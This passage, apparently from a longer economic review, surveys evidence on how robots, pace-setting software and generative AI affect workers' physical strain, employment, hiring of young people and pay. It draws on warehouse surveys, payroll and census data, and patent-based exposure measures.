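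Amazon reports more favourable figures, with 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022. These figures are more recent than the study's and do not appear to adjust for other differences between the sites. Amazon also says it has introduced new AI models to reduce the risk of repetitive-motion injuries at its workstations. If the models work, robotic sites may now cause fewer minor injuries than they did during the study. Amazon has denied under-reporting injuries, and told ISHN, a safety magazine, that a six-month federal investigation found no deliberate or systematic errors in its records.

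#### Robots, conveyors and carts

At another US retailer, the physical effects of automation on workers depended heavily on the type of robot. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 of the company's warehouses, calling the company Sigma. Some buildings used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in others workers pulled carts that could weigh hundreds of pounds.

Workers in the robotic buildings reported about the same physical demands as those in the cart buildings, even though the robots did the hauling. This is partly because the figures average over everyone in the building. Workers who picked and restocked goods reported more physical strain than colleagues in other roles in the cart buildings, but not in the robotic ones. The robots may therefore have helped the people who used them, though too little to show up in the overall comparison.

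Workers who stood at a fixed station while robots brought them shelves reported higher physical demands than those who walked with a robotic cart. They also had less variety in their work and less support from colleagues. A fixed station reduces walking but makes a worker repeat the same few movements all day.

Workers in robotic buildings also reported less say over their tasks, more fear of losing their jobs and lower job satisfaction than cart workers, although Sigma had not laid anyone off after installing robots. Conveyor workers gave similar answers on most of these questions. The comparisons cover only one company, and between 52% and 58% of workers responded. However, Kowalski found no strong link between the choice of technology and a building's size or workforce, which makes it less likely that Sigma put robots in its worst workplaces.

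The robots also cut the instruction new pickers needed from several weeks to about an hour, because pickers no longer had to know where goods were. In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing that expertise would tend to hold down pay, so pickers could lose bargaining power even as their work became lighter.

### Software that sets the pace

Supervisors used to allocate work and check how fast people did it. Software that takes over these cognitive tasks automates knowledge work, but the physical consequences fall on workers such as packers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes how employers set a required pace and compare it with data from each worker's handheld device.

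Such software can increase strain even in a warehouse without robots. It can also affect whether robots reduce strain. If a machine halves the walking and the required pace stays the same, the worker has an easier day. If the employer also doubles the required number of items, the worker's legs do less work but their wrists and shoulders do more. Burtch and colleagues' results do not show how much of the extra pace came from the robots and how much from the targets, because warehouses usually change both together.

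Evidence from outside warehouses is weaker. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* analysed survey answers from more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries. People who worked with AI, automated task allocation or automated tracking were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt less financially secure. The study does not show that the software caused this, and it includes office workers as well as manual ones.

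### AI and workers' health

AI that does cognitive tasks has had little visible effect on health so far. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and compared those in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no clear harm to wellbeing or mental health on average. Stella, quoted in HCAMag's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science*, said physical health seemed to have improved slightly, probably because jobs had become less physically intense. The researchers did find small falls in satisfaction with life and work when they relied on workers' own reports of using AI.

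The slight gain in physical health may come from older kinds of AI that inspected products or monitored machines, which would have reduced physical work directly. The data end before generative AI came into wide use, so they are a poor guide to its effects.

Software that automates office work can remove little physical strain. Only about 6% of American office and administrative jobs require more than light strength, so automating all of their paperwork would save very few people from lifting. Robots can reduce the strain on stockers and welders who keep their jobs, while clerks who keep theirs alongside AI will mostly go on sitting at desks.

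AI would have its larger physical effect on clerks who lose their jobs and take manual ones that are quick to learn, such as those in transportation and material moving. If 100 office workers moved into typical jobs in that group, the number whose work requires more than light strength would rise from about 6 to about 70. Starting heavy work would probably be hardest for older clerks.

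## Experiments and payroll data on generative AI

Office workers will crowd into manual jobs only if many of them lose their own jobs to AI. Economists have looked for signs of these losses since late 2022 in experiments, payroll records and surveys. AI clearly helps many people do office tasks faster, and fewer young Americans now hold the office jobs most exposed to it. It is less certain that AI caused the decline, or that manual workers have gained anything.

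### What experiments can test

An employer can give a chatbot to workers chosen by lottery. Workers with and without it are then alike on average, so a large difference in their later work almost certainly comes from the chatbot. Employers can also introduce it team by team and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Robots are too expensive and too hard to move for this, so the robot studies relied on instrumental variables and matched firms.

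*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A 2023 version of the study found a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents, and suggested that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

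A newer experiment compared people with different levels of education, who rarely do the same job within one firm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

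Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank to 0.14. Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Less educated participants who had used AI still did slightly better than those who had not, but they trailed more educated AI users by 0.20 standard deviations. The assistant had helped them do the task much more than it had taught them.

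AI sometimes helps stronger or more experienced workers most. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice raised revenues and profits for those who were already doing well and lowered them for the rest. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers that found gains mainly among experienced developers.

Gains on one task can leave most of a job unchanged. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave an AI tool to half of 7,137 office workers for six months. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, but the tool did little to change work that required coordination with colleagues.

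### Why faster work does not settle the number of jobs

Suppose that 100 support agents each resolve 20 complaints an hour. If each becomes 15% more productive and resolves 23, 87 agents can do the same work. Customers don't complain more just because answering them costs less, so the employer could do without the other 13 agents. By contrast, a software firm whose programmers become 15% more productive can cut its prices or add features, and if customers then buy more than 15% more software, it needs more programmers.

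Novices' larger gains from AI could also help or hurt their job prospects. Employers might hire more beginners because AI makes up for their inexperience, or fewer if they decide that experienced staff with AI can do beginners' work on top of their own. Experiments can't show which happens because they compare people who already have the work and don't measure later hiring.

### American payrolls since ChatGPT

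In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for changes in employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company. The August 2026 version uses data from January 2021 to June 2026 on a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age.

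| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The figures show no widespread loss of jobs. The study's headline number concerns the young, and comes from comparing the two rows for ages 22 to 25:

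shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in less exposed ones.

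The losses were largest where people use AI to do a task outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with records of what users ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Employment of the youngest workers grew about 10% less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use. Use that complements the worker was not associated with slower growth for this group, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

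Low-paid office workers are part of this pattern. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap was visible up to age 30 instead of 25. Experience may therefore protect receptionists, bank tellers and file clerks less than it protects lawyers or engineers.

### Young people in manual jobs, and pay

Most of the large occupations in the least exposed fifth are manual, including hand labourers, cleaners, forklift drivers, home health aides, construction labourers and plumbers. Early-career employment grew in about 60% of the occupations in the least exposed fifth, compared with about 30% in the most exposed fifth. But the 10% growth among less exposed young people covers three of the fifths, which also include nurses, schoolteachers and shop assistants, so it does not measure manual work alone.

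Results vary across manual jobs. In the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard for the study, employment of home health aides grew fastest among the youngest workers, while age made little difference among stock clerks. The dashboard also shows results for young men and young women separately.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Average change per year since November 2022 | Change over the past year |
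|---|---|---|
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |

Over the past year, employment fell faster among young women in the jobs least exposed to AI than among young men in the most exposed jobs. These women mostly work in cleaning or health care, which AI can hardly have automated, so jobs that are safe from AI can still disappear. However, the least exposed fifth of jobs holds only about 6% of the sample's workers, and one year's change in so small a group may not last.

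Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure to AI, so young manual workers did not get noticeably larger raises than young office workers. There is no sign so far that displaced clerks have crowded into manual jobs and pushed down wages there. At all ages, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed at the same firm.

The records leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, which can be part of the pay of programmers, electricians and waiters. The main sample also excludes part-time workers and has too few shops, restaurants and small firms, so it is a better guide to office work than to low-paid manual work.

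### Is AI the cause?

Critics have offered several other explanations for the fall in young people's employment. Fortune (2026) lists rising interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, remote work and disruption from the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed and, like some other papers, suggest interest rates as an alternative. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

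Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
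| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates explain the gap poorly. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the jobs hit hardest by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and does not separate young workers from old ones, so it could miss an effect on graduate hiring.

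Overhiring by technology firms is not enough to explain the gap either. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. A correction after the pandemic boom fits the early part of the decline better than the later part. Relative to other jobs, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, returned to its starting point by November 2022, and then fell about another 17 points.

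Education is the most serious difficulty. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, and something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as worse teaching during the pandemic. If so, the gap of 9 points after adjusting for education is closer to the truth. But this adjustment could also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range, but when they make all three adjustments together, chance alone could explain the remaining gap.

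A general shortage of vacancies would also hurt newcomers most. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low hiring rate, and notes that the information sector employs only 2.3% of them. Graduates start work later than others, so a hiring freeze could show up as a loss of exposed jobs at ages 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

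The timing of the decline suggests that AI was not the only cause. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Sabet and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims to show that the risk of unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. These records cover people who had a job and lost it, so they would largely miss graduates who were never hired.

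Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that factors other than AI played a role early on. When they compare young workers within the same firms, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically clear only in 2024. That is a more believable date for an effect of AI than late 2022, when few employers had begun to use it. However, these estimates have since become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

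The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Bureau weights its survey explain part of the disagreement, but the 19% figure still should not be applied to the whole country.

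### Danish workers and their employers

Danish data allow a more direct test, because they show which workers and employers use chatbots. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and used a difference-in-differences design to compare chatbot users with similar non-users.

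The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written.

Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American decline to AI.

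The Danish result is less decisive because workers in the other workplaces used AI too. About 40% of workers at employers with no chatbot policy, tools or training had used chatbots at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise further problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. Adopters may differ from other firms to begin with, as robot buyers did, and a firm may hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. The Danish records also end in 2024, the year the American within-firm decline first became clear.

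### Unemployment and observed use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used the official monthly household survey to study unemployment in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report for Anthropic. They counted an occupation as exposed if people already used Claude for many of its tasks at work, and gave more weight to tasks Claude did without much human help. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the most exposed quarter of workers. Their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers, but would miss a smaller one.

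The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, with no such fall for older workers. The estimate is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education, so they would not count as unemployed.

Anthropic sells the model whose effects the report measures, and its usage data cover only its own product. But the report's result matches the payroll study's, and both are consistent with employers keeping their current office workers and hiring fewer beginners.

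### Have manual workers gained?

In September 2026, newspapers reported that Americans without degrees had one of their best job markets in decades. The claim came from an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market think tank. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima describes the analysis in detail. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, compared each group's unemployment rate with its own record since 2003.

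By that standard, unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 without a college degree had rarely been lower. For graduates of the same age, it had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession. The more physical and in-person an occupation was, the lower its unemployment tended to be compared with its own past.

Graduates were still less likely to be unemployed, although the gap had narrowed. Among people aged 25 to 54, the unemployment rate over the year to July 2026 averaged 2.7% for those with degrees and 4.7% for those with only a high school diploma.

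Levanon attributes much of the change to the supply of workers. Older tradespeople are retiring, immigration has dropped, and more young Americans have degrees than ever. These trends would make manual work easier to find and graduate work harder to find even without AI. But he also thinks AI is doing some of the work that firms used to give to new graduates.

The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. If 80 of 100 young people are in the labour force and 8 of them are unemployed, the rate is 10%. If 4 of those 8 stop looking, it falls to about 5%, although nobody has found a job. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* argues that Americans aged 22 to 25 without degrees disproportionately gave up looking over the previous year, which lowered their unemployment rate in this way. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment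 advantage?*, from Indiana University, attributes the narrowing gap between graduate and non-graduate unemployment more to young non-graduates leaving the labour force than to struggling graduates. Nearly a quarter of younger people with a high school diploma are outside the labour force, compared with about one in seven graduates.

Pay is the clearest evidence against a blue-collar job boom. In *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, Guastella (2026) accepts that the pay gap between graduates and workers without degrees has narrowed over the past five years, but argues that it is no longer narrowing. More than a third of the jobs the American economy added in August 2026 were in restaurants and bars, where wages are low. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that wages have recently grown more slowly for workers without degrees than for graduates.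 It also finds that workers without degrees got only 24% of a year's job growth, although they make up most of the labour force.

The 24% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If older workers without degrees retire and fewer young people replace them, the number of jobs they hold can stagnate even when every applicant finds work quickly. But such a shortage of workers should also raise their relative pay, which has not happened recently. The fairest reading is that jobs for people without degrees have become easier to find relative to graduate jobs, but have not become better.

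Other figures from the Burning Glass Institute suggest a large fall in office hiring. In a November 2026 report with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, the institute counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to the Burning Glass report, most of the gap comes from workers firms never hired, and interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may have contributed along with AI.

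#### The opposite pattern in Britain

In Britain, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by between 5% and 10% after ChatGPT appeared, depending on how exposure is measured. Employment in the least exposed occupations was 2% to 4% below its 2021 level by the end of the period. These figures come from Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, which used official survey data up to March 2026.

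Nearly all of the fall in jobs was in construction, machine operation, warehousing and delivery. The number of jobs in care work, waiting tables and coffee shops grew, so low-paid manual work as a whole did not shrink.

AI probably explains little of this, since exposed occupations had been growing faster for 20 years. Serôdio blames the losses largely on the cost of building and producing things in Britain, including planning rules, electricity prices and payroll costs. Detailed planning approvals in England have fallen by about 37% since 2019, and brick deliveries in Great Britain by about 30% since 2018. Serôdio argues for making it easier to build, but falling output is a plausible reason to employ fewer bricklayers even if one disagrees with that remedy.

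The British counts combine all ages, so they could hide a fall in hiring of young workers, as the American totals do. They still show that workers with low exposure to AI can lose their jobs for other reasons, as scaffolders can when less is being built.

### How the early effects compare with those of robots

In both cases, much of the loss fell on people whom employers never hired. Young people accounted for about half of the net loss of factory jobs that robots caused in Germany, and in American payroll records the gap in jobs exposed to AI comes from reduced hiring. Large automation projects at Dutch firms also pushed some existing workers out, whereas young Americans in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one exception, a 2026 study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

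Generative AI also puts different workers at risk than robots did. Robots mostly replaced routine manual workers, many of them men without degrees. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the quarter of workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more than workers with no exposure, and were more likely to be women and to have degrees. Cooks, dishwashers and bartenders were among the 30% of workers with no measured exposure. Low-paid office jobs are the main exception to the link between exposure and higher pay. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers both rank among the ten most exposed occupations.

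The causal evidence is weaker for AI than for robots. Robot studies could use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument and follow the effects for 14 to 20 years. The AI payroll data cover the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, and the same instrument would not work because every country got chatbots at about the same time.

The short period matters most for low-paid manual workers, because robots hurt many of them indirectly, when laid-off factory workers spent less. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and experienced office workers have mostly kept their jobs and pay. Cafés, cleaners and taxi drivers have therefore lost little business so far, but they would lose much more if employers laid off experienced office staff.

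## Studies that put both kinds of automation on one scale

Studies of robots usually measure exposure in robots per 1,000 workers, while studies of generative AI measure it by how many of an occupation's tasks a chatbot could do. Because the units differ, the two sets of results cannot show which technology displaces more people.

To compare the automation of physical work and knowledge work directly, researchers need one measure that applies to both, and they can build it from the text of patents. A patent describes what an invention does, such as gripping boxes or sorting invoices, and a job description lists what a worker does. When the two are similar, the invention can probably do the task or help someone do it.

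### Robots, software and AI in patents

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Michael Webb scored American occupations separately for their exposure to robots, software and AI. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of patents for each technology. He then checked how often similar pairs appeared in the tasks of each occupation.

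The three technologies affected different workers. Robot scores were highest for occupations in the bottom half of the pay scale, software scores for those in the middle, and AI scores for those near the 90th percentile. People who had not finished high school were the most exposed to robots, and people with degrees were the most exposed to AI.

Webb tested the scores for robots and software against historical data. Employment and wages had fallen in the occupations most exposed to each technology, relative to other occupations. He then assumed that AI would replace workers in the same way, and predicted that it would narrow the pay gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1% unaffected.

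The prediction depends heavily on that assumption. Like other exposure scores, Webb's do not distinguish between replacing workers and helping them, and in 2020 there was little experience with AI to test the assumption against. The AI patents Webb used also came before generative AI, so they mostly covered software that classifies and predicts rather than software that writes.

### Matching two centuries of inventions with jobs

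Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, applied the same idea to American patents of every kind and to census occupations from 1850 onwards. Official job descriptions go back only to 1939, so they had a language model search the web and list each occupation's tasks in each decade, about 14 per occupation. They had another model summarise each patent.

They then converted every task and summary into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two texts can match even if they use different words. They counted a patent as relevant to a task if the pair was among the 5% most similar in that era:

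exposure of a task = patents relevant to the task ÷ all patents in the period

Many of the matches are sensible. A sewing machine patent from 1883 matched sewing machine operators most closely, patents for automatic telephone exchanges matched telephone operators, and e-commerce patents matched billing clerks and sales workers. Others are doubtful. The researchers match a spindle for cotton-picking machines to textile weavers, although such machines replaced field workers.

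The task lists are hardest to trust for the 19th century. For 1940, 1980 and 2010, they resemble the official descriptions, but perhaps only because the model found those descriptions online. William Kerr, an economist whose comment appears with the paper, warns that a language model could project today's knowledge onto the past. He suggests having people or other models check for tasks that seem out of place in, say, 1880.

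Kerr also points out that some inventions destroy jobs without resembling any of the tasks involved. Solar panels and batteries, for example, may affect coal miners' jobs more than any mining machine, even though a solar patent does not describe anything a miner does.

Inventors may also choose to work on occupations where labour is scarce or expensive, which would distort a simple comparison. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted the patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, an instrument that relies on ideas spreading between fields. For example, breakthroughs in information storage led to more computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s. They then related employment to the predicted part of exposure.

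The instrument works if the breakthroughs in storage were unrelated to demand for the workers whom computing later affected. It would fail if, for instance, a boom in office work had encouraged research in both storage and computing. The results are nearly the same with and without the instrument, so inventors' choices do not seem to have distorted the comparison much.

### Average exposure and concentrated exposure

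In the model behind the study, workers divide their time between tasks and can change the division when a machine takes over part of the job. The effect of new technology on an occupation then depends on the average exposure of its tasks and on how unevenly that exposure is spread. Take two invented occupations with four equally important tasks:

| Exposure score | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
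| Task 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Task 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Task 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Concentration (variance) | 0 | 300 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. In occupation A, machines get slightly better at every task, so the workers have no untouched task to move to. In occupation B, machines take over much of one task, and the workers spend the saved time on the other three. Each worker in B then produces more, so employers may want almost as many workers as before, or more.

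The model also includes the productivity effect, through the growth of the industry:

change in employment = −a × average exposure + b × concentration + effect of industry growth

In Liu and colleagues' main estimates, an occupation's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less over the next decade for each standard deviation of higher average exposure, and about 6.5 points more for each standard deviation of higher concentration. It would therefore take about two standard deviations of higher concentration to offset one of higher average exposure.

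Heavily exposed occupations usually have concentrated exposure as well. When the researchers left concentration out of the calculation, a one standard deviation increase in average exposure was associated with a loss of only 6 to 7 points. This estimate better reflects what happened to a typical exposed occupation.

These figures are poor at predicting what will happen to any single occupation. Employment growth over a decade had a standard deviation of about 75% across occupations, and exposure explains only a few per cent of that variation. The estimates are also weak for 1880 to 1920, when the census kept changing how it defined occupations.

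The evidence is less convincing for the second statistic than for the first. Christina Patterson, who also commented on the paper, notes that the language model lists 10 to 15 tasks for almost any job, so a toll collector gets about as many as a dentist. When she asked a model about telephone operators in the 1920s, it split connecting calls into several tasks, such as plugging in cords and watching lights. The automatic exchange eliminated that one core activity, but in the data it would appear to affect many tasks evenly.

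Exposure may therefore look concentrated mainly when machines take over minor tasks. If so, the estimate could reflect only that occupations survive when machines don't take over their core task, whether or not anyone moves to other work. Hand packers would then be at risk, because their job consists largely of one task. The estimated benefit of concentration also shrinks sharply and becomes much less certain once the researchers adjust for how manual or cognitive each occupation was initially.

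Industry growth offset some of the losses. In industries where the number of relevant patents grew one standard deviation faster, employment grew about 8 to 11 percentage points more over a decade. The calculation applies this growth equally to every occupation in the industry. Patterson objects that better long-distance lines raised demand for telephone service but could do little for operators who connected local calls, since a machine already did that work.

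### Manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks

Liu and colleagues compared physical work with knowledge work by dividing each occupation's exposure by type of task. The table shows the coefficients relating each part to employment growth over the following ten years. The researchers do not state a unit for these coefficients, so the signs are more informative than the sizes.

| Type of task exposed | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
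|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.77 | −2.57 |
| Cognitive | +5.29 | −1.31 |
| Interpersonal | −1.07 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.69 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Inventions that resembled manual tasks were associated with job losses in both periods, while those that resembled cognitive tasks were associated with job gains in the earlier period and losses in the later one. Calculating machines helped accountants add up ledgers, and firms then employed more accountants. Later, computers could do some office tasks from start to finish. Liu and colleagues think these were probably routine tasks, which fits the long decline of secretarial and billing jobs.

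Automating knowledge work has therefore had less consistent effects on jobs than automating physical work. It created office jobs in one period and destroyed them in another, and the effect reversed when the technology changed. Generative AI is another change in the technology, so neither period is a safe guide to its effects.

The results for interpersonal tasks, such as persuading or caring for people, are too imprecise to show that these tasks protect a job. Few inventions resembled these tasks, and the margins of error are several times as large as the estimates.

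Inventions have targeted manual tasks more often than cognitive ones. In 1850, about 88% of the close matches between patents and tasks involved manual tasks, according to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. By 2010, after decades of computerisation, the manual share had fallen to about 60% and the cognitive share had risen from about 8% to 36%. The exact trend is uncertain because the researchers set a new threshold for a close match in each decade.

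The losses fell on some manual workers much more than others. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in low-skill services grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than in production, transport and construction. Liu and colleagues attribute about half of this gap to technology. High-skill jobs outpaced the same middle group by 2.1 points a year, and they attribute 43% of that gap to technology. Technology was already contributing to both gaps in the period from 1910 to 1960, which supports the view that polarisation began before computers.

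#### Which workers bore the losses

Liu and colleagues also followed age groups from one census to the next. In occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher, employment of workers initially aged 46 to 65 grew 11.4 percentage points less over ten years. The difference was 6.7 points for those initially aged 26 to 45, and too small to distinguish from zero for those initially aged 16 to 25. The number of new young entrants grew 9 points less in the more exposed occupations.

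Past technologies drove out older workers and discouraged young ones. Since 2022, however, American payroll data have shown an employment gap only among the young. The payroll figures cover less than four years, while the census figures cover a decade, so losses among older office workers could still appear later.

In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) used tax records to link breakthrough patents to the earnings of individual American workers, including those who later changed employer or occupation. When exposure to these patents rose by one standard deviation, workers' later earnings fell by an average of 1.3%. Older and less educated workers lost more than average.

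The best-paid workers in an occupation lost about 2.5% of their earnings. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of skills that took years to acquire. A master glass blower earned more than a beginner because of his skill, and a machine that made the skill obsolete removed that advantage.

By contrast, a 2023 Swedish study by Edin and others, cited by Kerr, found that people who started out in declining occupations earned about 5% less over their careers, and those at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale earned about 10% less. The study covers occupations that declined for any reason, including imports, so it does not directly contradict the American one. But it does mean that low-paid workers in a shrinking occupation will not necessarily lose less than their better-paid colleagues.

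### What the same model predicts for AI

Liu and colleagues then used the model to project how AI would change demand for different occupations over the next ten years. They made several assumptions:

- AI can do all cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn.
- Cognitive tasks that take one to five years to learn are half exposed, and those that take longer are not exposed.
- AI does not do manual or interpersonal tasks.
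- The cost of AI falls by 14% a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015. Over ten years this adds up to about 78%.
- AI replaces people in the tasks it can do, as readily as past inventions did, and creates no new tasks for them.

Another version of the projection uses ratings by Eloundou and others (2024) of how much language models could speed up each task. The table shows the projected change in demand per year. "Middle-skill manual jobs" are those in production, transport and construction.

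| Occupations | Compared with | Main projection | With Eloundou ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth | Least educated fifth | −0.65% | −1.21% |
| Managers | Middle-skill manual jobs | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales workers and professionals | Middle-skill manual jobs | −0.29% | −0.82% |
| Clerks and technicians | Middle-skill manual jobs | −0.85% | −1.12% |
| Fifth with the most women | Fifth with the fewest women | −0.53% | −0.56% |

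AI would partly reverse the 20th-century pattern by favouring occupations whose workers are lower paid, less educated and more often male. Demand for clerks and technicians would gradually fall by about 8% over ten years, relative to the manual jobs.

Low-paid office workers would not share in the gain. Clerks lose more than managers, and occupations whose workers have a mid-level education shrink more than those whose workers have the most education. The gain goes mainly to manual workers, many of whom earn more than data entry keyers or telemarketers.

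The model projects only how occupations do relative to one another, so the winners might not have more work than before. If AI cut demand for clerks by 10% and for builders by 2%, a projection that builders would do better than clerks would be correct, even though builders would have fewer jobs. The model also leaves out income from owning AI companies, which could widen inequality at the very top even if pay became more equal.

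Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation gives the opposite result, that AI hurts low-skill workers most, because it lets AI spread into all kinds of simple tasks, including physical ones.

The assumption that AI stays out of physical work is therefore the crucial one. Kerr accepts the projection if AI remains purely cognitive but notes that firms are investing heavily in combining it with robots. If they succeed, he thinks nobody can say which occupations will face the most competition from machines. The limit on how much training a task can require matters less to manual workers, because raising it would mostly increase the losses among professionals and managers.

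The projected losses for women also drew criticism. At the conference where the researchers presented the paper, Michèle Tertilt observed that many women work as teachers, nurses and childcare workers, who spend only a few hours on tasks that AI could do. The model gives each task on its list equal weight, so it may exaggerate the effect on these workers. Papanikolaou replied that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work, which would mean that the projection applies more to female clerks than to female nurses.

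New technology can also affect jobs in ways that no list of tasks would suggest. Kerr uses the smartphone as an example. In the mid-2000s, forecasters could have foreseen that people would use it for maps and payments, but few would have guessed that its largest effect on work so far would be ride-hailing.

### Robots and software in the same industries

Some researchers use records of the machines in each industry instead of patents. With panel data, which track the same countries and industries over many years, they can check whether employment fell where robots or software spread faster.

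Blanas, Gancia and Lee's *Who Is Afraid of Machines?* (2019) covers 30 industries in ten rich countries from 1982 to 2005. It examines three kinds of technology (computers and communications equipment, software, and robots) and divides workers by education, age and sex. Software and robots both reduced demand for young workers, women and people with low or medium levels of education, especially in manufacturing. They raised demand for older workers, men and the highly educated, especially in services.

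In these years, software and robots harmed largely the same groups, as the routine-task hypothesis predicts. The contrast between robots and AI in Webb's scores is therefore fairly new and does not apply to knowledge-work automation in general.

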